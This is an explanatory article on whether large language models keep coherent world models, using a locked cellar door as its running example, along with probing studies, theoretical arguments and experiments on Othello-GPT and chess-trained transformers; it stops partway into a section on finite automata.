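# Do large language models build coherent world models? Tracking state in text, text games and generated stories

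## What does it mean for a language model to have a world model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People use such models to write stories, run text adventures and operate computers. These tasks all depend on facts that earlier text established and later text may never repeat. Researchers disagree about whether the models keep track of such facts or only produce text that sounds as if they did. This is usually described as a dispute over whether they have a world model, meaning a representation of a world's states, and of how one state leads to the next, that a system can use to predict what follows. The world may be real or invented, so a chessboard and the house in a short story both count.

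### The cellar door

In the first scene of a story, Mara locks a cellar door, drops the only key down a well and leaves the house. Ten scenes later someone opens the door.

The state of this small world is everything true at one moment that affects what can happen next. Here, the door is locked, the key is in the well, there is no other key, and Mara is elsewhere. The colour of the door is part of the state only if it affects what can happen next. A transition is the change from one state to the next, caused by an action or by the passage of time. Most transitions change very little. When Mara walks out, her location changes but the door stays as it was. The persistent state consists of the facts that hold until something in the world changes them. They still hold after nine scenes set in another town, even if nobody mentions the cellar in any of them.

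*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard notation. If s_t is the state at time t and a_t is the action, the next state follows the distribution p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). An observer receives only an observation o_t, which depends on the state but may leave most of it out. This is called partial observation. For example, "The cellar door was shut" fits a locked door and an unlocked one equally well, so a reader has to check the history of observations and actions to know which it is.

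Some consequences follow without anyone writing them down. Anyone in the cellar when Mara turned the key is shut in, unless there is another way out. Mara cannot lend the key to a friend. A later scene can respect these consequences, break them, or change the facts behind them:

| What happens in scene eleven | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Tom turns the handle and the door swings open. | No. Nothing has unlocked it. |
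| Mara takes the cellar key out of her coat. | No. Nobody has fetched it from the well. |
| Tom pulls the key up with a magnet on a rope and lets himself in. | Yes. The key moves first, then the lock changes. |
| Tom breaks the lock with a crowbar. | Yes, and the key is still in the well afterwards. |
| Tom finds the door shut. | Yes, though it would also fit if the writer had forgotten the lock. |
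| A neighbour produces a second key. | That depends on who called the first one "the only key". |

The facts a story has established so far are its canon, and a contradiction is a claim that conflicts with canon when no narrated change explains the difference. Contradictions can be hard to judge, as the neighbour's key shows. A second key is a mistake if the narrator said there was only one, but a plot twist if only Mara believed that. A mystery writer may also open the door in scene eleven and wait until scene fourteen to explain how, so a checker who stops reading at scene eleven will record an error that the finished story does not contain.

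### A stored variable and a stretch of text

In classic interactive fiction, where the player acts by typing, a program holds the game's state. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that generates such games and stores the state as a list of facts. Each possible action is a rule that removes some facts, keeps others and adds new ones. The rule for opening a container requires the container to be closed and in the same room as the player. It replaces "closed" with "open" and keeps both locations. Facts that the rule doesn't mention also stay on the list, so the program does no extra work to preserve them.

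People who write these games often use a programming language called Inform. The example door in Inform's *Doors* has the attributes "openable lockable locked" and a property, `with_key`, that names the one object that fits. Inform's built-in rule for locking, reproduced at the IF Archive, checks that the person is holding that object. According to the Inform 7 Handbook, either a player with the right key or the author's own code can unlock a door. If an author creates a locked door with no key, Writing with Inform's *Things* warns that the player is "permanently out of luck". Mara's door would behave almost the same way. However many scenes or commands had passed, the program would look up one value, find "locked" and reject the command to open the door. It would also reject the crowbar unless the author had written code to allow it.

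The player of a text game sees little of the game's full state. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) covers Jericho, a collection of classic games in which each game's full state includes a hidden tree of objects and a large block of its memory. Even the commands "look" and "inventory" may not reveal all of that state.

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, p(x_0, …, x_n) = ∏ p(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}). The model has no variable that records, for example, whether a door in a story is open. The context window is the longest stretch of text the model can take in at once. If a character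 loses a key in the first scene, and that scene has fallen outside the window, the model has no access to the loss unless later text repeats it.

Most current models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text (in a language model, only earlier ones). A small network called an MLP then transforms what it finds at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream:

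h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention adds its output. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. If the model represents in scene eleven that the door is locked, its activations must encode that fact, and attention must have brought the information forward from the sentence about Mara or from a later token that already encoded it.

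Software usually keeps the activations for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but the text and the model's fixed weights fully determine those activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the models as functions without memory, so any state that one call should pass to the next has to go into the next prompt. One difference from the game program is the amount of work required. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a player who holds a secret in mind, and can answer each new question with the same amount of work, with a stateless player, whose work grows with the number of questions already answered.

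Facts that never appear in the text are a harder case. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a secret word and answer a player's guesses. Suppose the conversation so far fits two words that call for different answers to the next guess. A model that sees only the conversation gives the same distribution of answers whichever word is the secret, so it cannot be right for both. This proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that always settled on the same word after the same opening could work it out again each turn without storing it, but the models tested did not manage this. Baldelli and colleagues copied each conversation into several branches, asked for the word in one, and asked in the others whether it was some other word that fitted equally well. Chat models of every size tested failed, as did several systems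 that retrieve saved notes. Models became consistent again when they had a private notepad that carried over from turn to turn.

This argument applies to a culprit whom the model has "decided on" but not yet named, unless the system saves the model's hidden reasoning, which standard chat interfaces discard between turns. It doesn't apply to Mara's key, because the text records where the key went.

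### Representation, consistency and simulation

People who argue over whether a language model has a world model may have different claims in mind. In a text game set in a house with a locked door, the representation claim is that the model's activations encode that the door is locked. The consistency claim is that everything the model writes about the house fits a single state at each moment, whatever its activations encode. The simulation claim, the strongest of the three, is that the model can predict what any action would do to the house well enough to replace the game program.

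Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, state the representation claim formally. One way to label a house as locked or unlocked is to inspect it. Another is to describe the house in text, run the text through the first part of a network, and apply a simple function, such as a linear one, to the activations. If the two methods give the same labels, the activations contain a world model of that aspect of the house. In symbols, φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where φ₁ is the direct labelling, α turns the world into text, f₁ is the first part of the network and g is the simple function.

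Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. An equally simple function should not be able to compute the label directly from the input, because then the network has contributed nothing. The label also should not be easy to read off the output, because a network built to answer "locked or unlocked?" will hold the answer somewhere inside. Their definition leaves out the effects of actions, so a network could meet it without representing what a crowbar does.

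Evidence that a model is consistent comes from its outputs, which must include places where it could have contradicted itself. If a story mentions a cellar door once and never returns to it, the story can't show whether the model would have described the door consistently. Researchers can test this by bringing up the door again after a long gap and asking about it in more than one way, or by having the model write several different continuations of the same story.

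Evidence that a language model can simulate an environment comes from comparing its predictions with what the real environment returns. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, and trains it to match the observation the environment actually returned. A text world simulator makes these predictions for a text game. The test has to include actions that are rare in ordinary stories. It also has to include rollouts, which are long runs where each prediction becomes part of the input to the next.

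Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a stored table of move sequences. Its outputs would be perfectly consistent, but hardly anyone would say it had a model of the game. Quanta Magazine reported a less artificial case in September 2025, in which a language model gave nearly perfect routes through Manhattan without having learned a coherent street map. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. A model can also encode a fact correctly and still contradict it. If its activations encode that the door is locked in a form that later layers never use, the model can still write that the door swung open.

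A model can tell consistent stories without being able to simulate a world accurately, because a storyteller chooses the events and can avoid difficult ones, while a simulator has to respond to whatever the player types. Zhu makes the related point that a model trained on text to predict plausible sequences does not necessarily predict the effects of actions accurately, especially unfamiliar actions or long chains of them. Conversely, a model that receives a complete list of facts before every step might predict each step correctly and still lose track of a key when it has only ten scenes of prose to work from.

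Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* also describes intermediate grades of world model, using a scale devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT that runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a simulator. A map of Mara's house shows where things are. An orrery also shows how they normally move. Only a simulator can work out what would have happened if the well had been dry. Mitchell places tracking who does what in a story at about the level of the orrery. When she wrote, she knew of little evidence that language models contain detailed simulators of cause and effect.

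### Reading and editing activations

The main tool for testing the representation claim is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. For the cellar door, they would write a few thousand short stories, half ending with the door locked and half with it unlocked. They would run each story through the model, record the activations h at one layer on the last token, and fit a linear classifier, ŷ = g(Wh + b), to predict whether the door is locked. Only the classifier is trained. If it does well on stories it has not seen, the fact is decodable at that layer.

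Belinkov noted in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that it is less obvious what else a probe's success implies. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the state. If the word "locked" appears mostly in stories where the door ends up locked, a probe that detects the word will look like one that detects the state. Stories in which Mara locks the door and Tom later unlocks it would separate the two. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If a probe reaches 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, the result mainly shows that the probe is good at memorising. A poor score does not show that the network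 lacks the fact, because the network may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. The network may compute it at an early layer and never use it, which would not change the probe's accuracy. Researchers test whether the model uses the information through causal interventions, in which they edit the activations that supposedly represent it and check whether the output changes accordingly.

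One kind of edit removes information. If w is the direction along which the probe separates "locked" from "unlocked", amnesic probing subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of the network then runs on h̃. If the model handles the door worse, that is evidence that it was relying on this direction. But an imperfect erasure can also damage neighbouring information, which could itself explain the drop in performance. If nothing changes, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

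In activation patching, researchers instead take the relevant component from a story in which the door is locked and insert it into the same story with the door unlocked. If the continuation changes from Tom walking in to Tom rattling the handle, the model uses what the probe found. Li and colleagues describe an early experiment of this type, from 2017, on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed its value at one, the network wrote positive text, and at zero it wrote negative text. The neuron influenced the sentiment of the text but did not determine which character came next.

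Patching requires a choice of layer and token, and the wrong choice can make a real representation seem to have no effect. This is harder in a transformer because several layers may read and rewrite the same fact in the residual stream, and an effective edit may have to change all of them. The result is also evidence only about the kind of text the researchers used. A representation that affects what a model writes in two-paragraph stories about doors may play no part when the same model writes chapter thirty of a novel. Li and colleagues call a world model that works only for some inputs "local", and they suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

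## Why do researchers disagree about whether predicting text produces a world model?

A 2022 survey asked natural language processing researchers whether some models trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, they split almost evenly. Models have improved greatly since then, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) still describes disputes about their capacities as "starkly polarized". The two sides disagree about what training on text can produce and about what should count as a world model.

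### The argument from prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word "is learning a world model". Going by the passage that Mitchell quotes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Text is a projection of the world. What people write depends on what happened and on what they know and want.
2. To predict the next word accurately across many different texts, a network has to take account of the things the words depend on.
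3. Training rewards accurate prediction.
4. So training produces a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world.

Suppose a story about Mara's house continues "Tom turned the handle, and the door". A network that has kept track of the lock can give "held" a higher probability than "opened". Over many such stories, it will predict the next word better than a network that hasn't kept track.

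The last step of the argument is the weakest, because training rewards accuracy and a compact model of doors and keys is only one way to achieve it. A network could instead learn thousands of narrow rules, for example that doors tend to stay shut when the word "locked" appeared a few sentences earlier. These rules would fail only in unusual stories. Few words in a novel depend on a fact from ten scenes before, so a network also loses little accuracy overall by forgetting it. The argument gives a reason to expect some tracking of state, but it doesn't establish how much.

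Some critics make the opposite mistake, concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens because its training minimises errors in predicting the next one. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. A training objective does not fully describe the computations that a network learns in order to meet it. Chat models also go through further training that rewards other things, such as helpful answers.

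### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a proof in place of a plausible story about training. They show that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment's transitions. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
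- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state.
- Given a goal and the history so far, the agent always picks the same action.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the cellar and then opening the door, or a choice between several such sequences.

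In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticking door opens on 35% of pushes, and the experimenter wants to work out this figure from the agent's behaviour. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If it first rings a bell, the door must open on at most r of the next 20 pushes. If it first lights a lamp, the door must open on more than r of them. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

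The experimenter repeats this with r set to 0, 1, 2 and so on. At r = 6, "more than six" has a 58% chance, so a perfect agent lights the lamp. At r = 7, "at most seven" has a 60% chance, so it rings the bell. The agent switches at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35. Doing the same for every state and action recovers the whole table of transitions.

Real agents make mistakes, which blurs the point where they switch. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

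|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticking door and a failure rate of 20%, the error is at most about 0.17 if the agent can handle goals with 20 subgoals, and about 0.05 if it can handle 200. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore encode a more accurate model. It can still be badly wrong about rare transitions, because a small absolute error may be many times larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though it failed some goals completely.

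The theorem doesn't apply directly to a model that only writes text. Using it requires specifying the environment, the actions the model can take there and how often the model reaches its goals. If the environment is the text so far and each action adds a token, the transitions are trivial, and the theorem would recover a model of how text gets longer, with no information about the cellar. If the environment is Mara's house, the model isn't acting in it. Stories also violate the theorem's assumptions, because some states can never return after a character dies or a letter burns, and the text reveals only part of each state.

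Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with goals only for the next step needs no world model, because nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its choices, even if those choices are optimal. This doesn't establish that next-token prediction needs no world model, since a language model outputs a probability for every possible token, which carries much more information than a single chosen action.

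Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals still refer to the real state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A writer whom readers judge only by the words on the page is closer to this case. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also allow partial observation, but assume that the environment can be reset. They show that an agent must encode a model of its future observations.

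The theorem also doesn't show whether an agent uses the model it encodes, for example to plan, or whether any existing system is general enough to need one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem as proof that general agents require world models, and in the next sentence says that a general world model for language environments is still missing.

### What text leaves out

The best-known argument against learning about the world from text is that of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*:

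1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. What they communicate concerns something outside language, such as a room, a bank account or an imagined world.
2. The training data of a language model contains only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a model trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning.

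They illustrate this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

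Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request in 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chat models handle such requests easily, so the bear request no longer separates people from language models. This matters for Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". A defender can answer that today's chat models have had other training too, including on human ratings of their answers and often on images, but then the argument no longer covers the models that most people use.

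Millière and Buckner describe two philosophical challenges to the third premise. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that words refer to things through a history of use going back to whoever first named them, so a model trained on human text may inherit the connection. A person can likewise refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations between concepts, which text records in great detail. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning even though no such machine exists. Critics of this second challenge doubt that statistical correlations between words amount to the inferences that are supposed to give concepts their meaning.

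Keeping a story consistent takes less than what Bender and Koller call understanding. The octopus in their thought experiment has never seen a coconut, but it could learn from the messages it intercepts that someone who gives a coconut away no longer has it. That would be enough to keep track of who has the coconut.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a broader claim, which Mitchell also quotes: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The argument is that people rarely write down what everybody knows about how objects move, fall and break. On this view, predicting words gives a model no direct practice at predicting such events, so the training objective is wrong and more text will not fix it. LeCun wants AI systems to have a separate predictive model of the world.

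The best reply is that this argument holds models to the standard of human intelligence. A model could fall far short of that standard and still track where a key is, because the text describes where the key went. Millière and Buckner also cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On that view, representing the world depends on whether training has rewarded the network for getting facts about the world right, as later training on human preferences can do.

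### Explicit records and local rules

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, published in June 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of a set of entities. Ordinary software such as video games and chess programs has one. Marcus argues that nobody can point to where a language model stores everything about a given character, or to the procedure that updates that record. Language models also make the kind of mistakes one would expect if no such record existed. For example, ChatGPT could explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then attempt that move. Marcus concludes that language models have no world models and rely on mimicry instead.

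The chess examples came from models that OpenAI has since replaced, including o3, so they are evidence only about the models of 2025. The argument about missing records is more durable. The obvious reply to it is that a network can spread a fact over many activations, and a probe may find it there even though no programmer put it in. Marcus accepts one solid result of this kind, from a network trained on the board game Othello, but knows of none in more complicated settings.

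Marcus also responds to Richens and colleagues, arguing that a function that predicts the next state differs from a representation of lasting entities and their properties, and probably won't be enough for general intelligence. Marcus's position would therefore stand even if the theorem were entirely correct. This part of the dispute is about definitions, but the definitions lead to different predictions. Marcus expects models to stop encoding facts reliably as the facts grow in number and complexity.

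*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday reasoning problems in which changing a single word made both people and language models more or less accurate, although both wordings seemed to call on the same world model. Inattention and guessing could not fully explain the people's errors. If such inconsistency proved that a model has no world model, it would prove the same about people. The finding does not show that models reason well. It could also mean that people rely on shallow patterns more than they think.

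Mitchell herself argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025) that networks may get most answers right by combining a very large number of local rules. Simpler systems have relied on such rules. One image classifier learned to call skin lesions malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often put rulers next to malignant ones. Researchers who examined the Othello network found many rules about small parts of the board, and some of these rules contradicted each other. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles.

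Mitchell suggests that people form abstract models partly because their working memory is small and they can't learn millions of special cases. A large network can, so it has less need to find the general rule. A network that relies on special cases will work on familiar material but fail on material that is new enough. The best reply is that if a large collection of rules produces the right state in almost every case, and the network's output depends on that state, it's hard to see why the collection should not count as a model, even an untidy one. Mitchell grants that people probably use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb too.

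### World models by degree and by domain

Millière and Buckner distinguish a minimal definition of a world model from two stricter ones, so they don't give a single yes or no answer. Under the minimal definition, a world model is a representation whose parts are related in the same way as the things they represent, and the system's success at its task depends on that representation being accurate. In the cellar door example, the model's activations would have to relate Mara, the key and the lock as the story does, and the text it writes would have to depend on those relations.

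One stricter definition adds global coherence. Different sequences of events can lead a story to "door locked, key in the well", and a coherent model would treat the result as the same situation each time. The other stricter definition requires that the system can run its model "offline" to work out what would happen before committing to anything. A writer does this when considering whether Tom could get the key out with a magnet. Millière and Buckner judge that the Othello network meets the minimal definition, but it appears to lack global coherence, and they see no evidence that it plays out future moves. They say it is more controversial whether general language models meet even the minimal definition for the real world.

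Probing and editing a model's activations can help distinguish a wrong representation from a missing one, which counting contradictions in its text can't do. Suppose a model writes that Tom walks through the locked door. If a probe reads "unlocked" at that point, and editing the activations to "locked" makes the model write that the door stops him, the model probably represented the state of the lock but got it wrong.

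Recent evidence suggests that results depend on the domain. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports on five language models that wrote world models in a form software can run. Of the 134 valid world models for games, 28 matched the reference exactly, and the usual fault was extra structure, such as states that the reference lacked. Agreement with the reference varied more between games than between language models. On open-ended situations, all 27 attempts by Claude Opus 5 and all 27 by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the validity checks, compared with 16 or 17 for each of the others. Those two still built different kinds of world, with chance events in 10 of 11 world models from Claude and one of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The language models wrote these world models on request, so the written versions may differ from whatever the networks encode while telling a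 story.

### Two small studies of chat models

In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein tested the chat model GPT-4o by studying its errors. Correct answers agree with each other simply because they are correct, so mistakes are more informative. If a language model has a single internal map with one city in the wrong place, the same error should appear in directions, distances and lists of neighbouring towns. GPT-4o's mistakes stayed the same when they reworded a prompt or translated it into another language, but often changed when a substantially different prompt required the same underlying information. Several partial world models would produce this pattern, as would a single world model that the network does not always use.

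Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test that psychologists use to study how people imagine machines. They gave four models from 2023 and 2024 the drawing code for 810 diagrams of pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which the pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a weight. The true values ranged from 1 to 5. The models gave the exact answer 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. Their estimates rose with the true value, and they mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. But the number of pulleys predicted their estimates best. Once Robertson and Wolff controlled for this and other visible features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true value. The models were mostly counting pulleys, which is a reasonable shortcut because systems with more pulleys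 usually have a greater advantage.

In a second study, the models compared a working system with a jumble of the same parts and picked the working one 81% of the time. The reasons they gave often described the jumble as if it worked. The third study used a harder comparison, in which the parts of the useless system were connected but pulling the rope moved nothing. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus together scored 51%, about chance. GPT-4o alone reached 55%, but getting a pair right did not make it more likely to get the same pair right with the two sides swapped.

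The models could distinguish a pulley system from a jumble of parts, but could not trace how force passes along the rope. This fits Mitchell's account better than Sutskever's. The result is narrow, though, because the models had to reconstruct a drawing from coordinates before they could reason about it, and a failure at that step would look the same as a failure to understand pulleys. Newer models have since replaced all those tested in both studies.

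### Evidence that would count against each position

Li and colleagues observe that arguments about world models often depend on whether good performance will carry over to new kinds of input. A correct answer to a familiar question is consistent with every position in this debate, so a useful test has to use situations that the training text did not cover.

| Position | What would count against it |
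|---|---|
| Sutskever: accurate prediction produces a usable world model | Models get better at predicting text, but no better at tracking state in unfamiliar situations. |
| Bender and Koller: form alone cannot give meaning | A model trained only on text, with no images or human ratings, reliably gives practical help with objects and situations that are new to it. |
| LeCun: predicting text is the wrong objective | A model trained only on text predicts physical events that nobody has described as well as a system trained on video or on its own actions. |
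| Marcus: language models lack persistent, updatable records | Editing the activations that stand for one character changes everything a model later writes about that character, and this still works with hundreds of characters and facts. |
| Mitchell: many local rules do most of the work | A model treats the same situation alike however the story reached it, and continues to predict correctly after the rules of the world change. |

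The theorem of Richens and colleagues is proved, so no experiment can refute it, but an experiment can show that a particular model does not meet its assumptions. The view that world models come in degrees is hard to refute because it allows for almost any mixture of results. It would be of little use if a model's coherence in one domain predicted its coherence in every other, because a model that kept track of a chessboard could then be trusted to keep track of a novel too.

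## What do models trained on game moves and street routes learn?

Nobody can list everything that is true in a novel, so it is hard to check whether a language model has kept track of it all. Board games and street maps avoid this problem, because a short program can compute the exact state after any sequence of moves and list the possible next moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess for this reason. Most of the networks in this research are small transformers trained only on lists of moves, so researchers know exactly what information they had.

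### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4. They gave the network no rules, no board and no information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened with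 C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A more powerful probe, a small two-layer network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the worry that a probe this powerful may itself have computed the board. But the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so training had made the board much easier to recover.

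To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited that representation. In each of 1,000 positions, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit at each layer from the middle of the network onwards. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most likely moves and counted the mistakes. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position. The average would have been 2.68 if its predictions had not changed.

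In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce, and the average was 0.06 mistakes. Such boards could not have come up in training, so the result is hard to explain unless the network works out legal moves from the board that its activations encode.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained the probes to predict whether each disc was black or white, but Othello-GPT encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This encoding is natural because the rules are the same for both players. Since "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, working out a disc's colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.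 Linear probes trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the colours.

The simpler code also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding a multiple of one vector to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

In this formula, x is the original activation, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 mistakes per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. A linear probe is too simple to compute an Othello board, which largely resolves the concern about powerful probes.

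Similarly, a network given a story about a cellar might encode whether the character in the current scene can get in, and a probe for "locked" could miss that information.

The board did not fully explain Othello-GPT's predictions, though. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 mistakes on average, so the network seems to use the shortcuts as well as the board.

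### How the network works out the board

Mitchell bases her comparison with Ptolemy on evidence for many local rules, which comes from studying individual neurons. One neuron in Othello-GPT responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the model's encoding of the board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. That is right if the new disc trapped the discs in that line. If it trapped discs in another direction instead, the rule can give the wrong answer, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

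Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how active the neuron would be. The trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

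They also removed only the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a particular square legal. For squares away from the centre, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but in most positions something else in the network also supported the move. Singh and colleagues mention other research that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, and these circuits don't fit short rules. Even so, Othello-GPT seems to compute much of the board from hundreds of partial rules for particular squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule for the whole board.

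### Chess models and hostile opponents

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) repeated the experiment with real chess games, training a network to predict the next character of the game record. Linear probes again recovered the board from the network's activations, and edits to this internal board confirmed that the network used it. The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict their next moves. Adding a "skill" vector to its activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

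*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) applied a stricter test. It calls a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every valid history. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on different datasets and objectives. On ordinary games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. They then had each model play against a program designed to elicit illegal moves. On each turn, the program picked the legal move after which the model gave the most probability to an illegal reply.

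None of the models was sound. A model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this program. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in under 40% of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each player. Its lower failure rate therefore depended partly on staying in familiar positions. Many of the models also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data.

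Balogh and Jelasity also question whether these networks use the boards that probes find. A second program, which tried to make the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible, was much less effective at causing illegal moves. For the models trained on the largest datasets, more than 80% of the illegal moves it did cause were also illegal on the probe's board. In those cases, the activations contained the information needed to reject the move, but the model made it anyway.

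This result need not contradict the editing experiments, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues began their edits in the middle of the network. By the last layer, a model may already have used the board to choose its move. The new result shows that a readable board doesn't guarantee legal play, but it doesn't show that earlier layers never use the board.

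### When two histories lead to the same state

Counting legal moves is a weak test of state tracking even without a hostile opponent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why using a deterministic finite automaton, a simple mathematical description of a world written W = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states, Σ is the set of possible actions, and q₀ is the starting state. The function δ gives the one state that results from taking a given action in a given state. F is the set of acceptable states, here every state except a "reject" state for sequences that have broken the rules.

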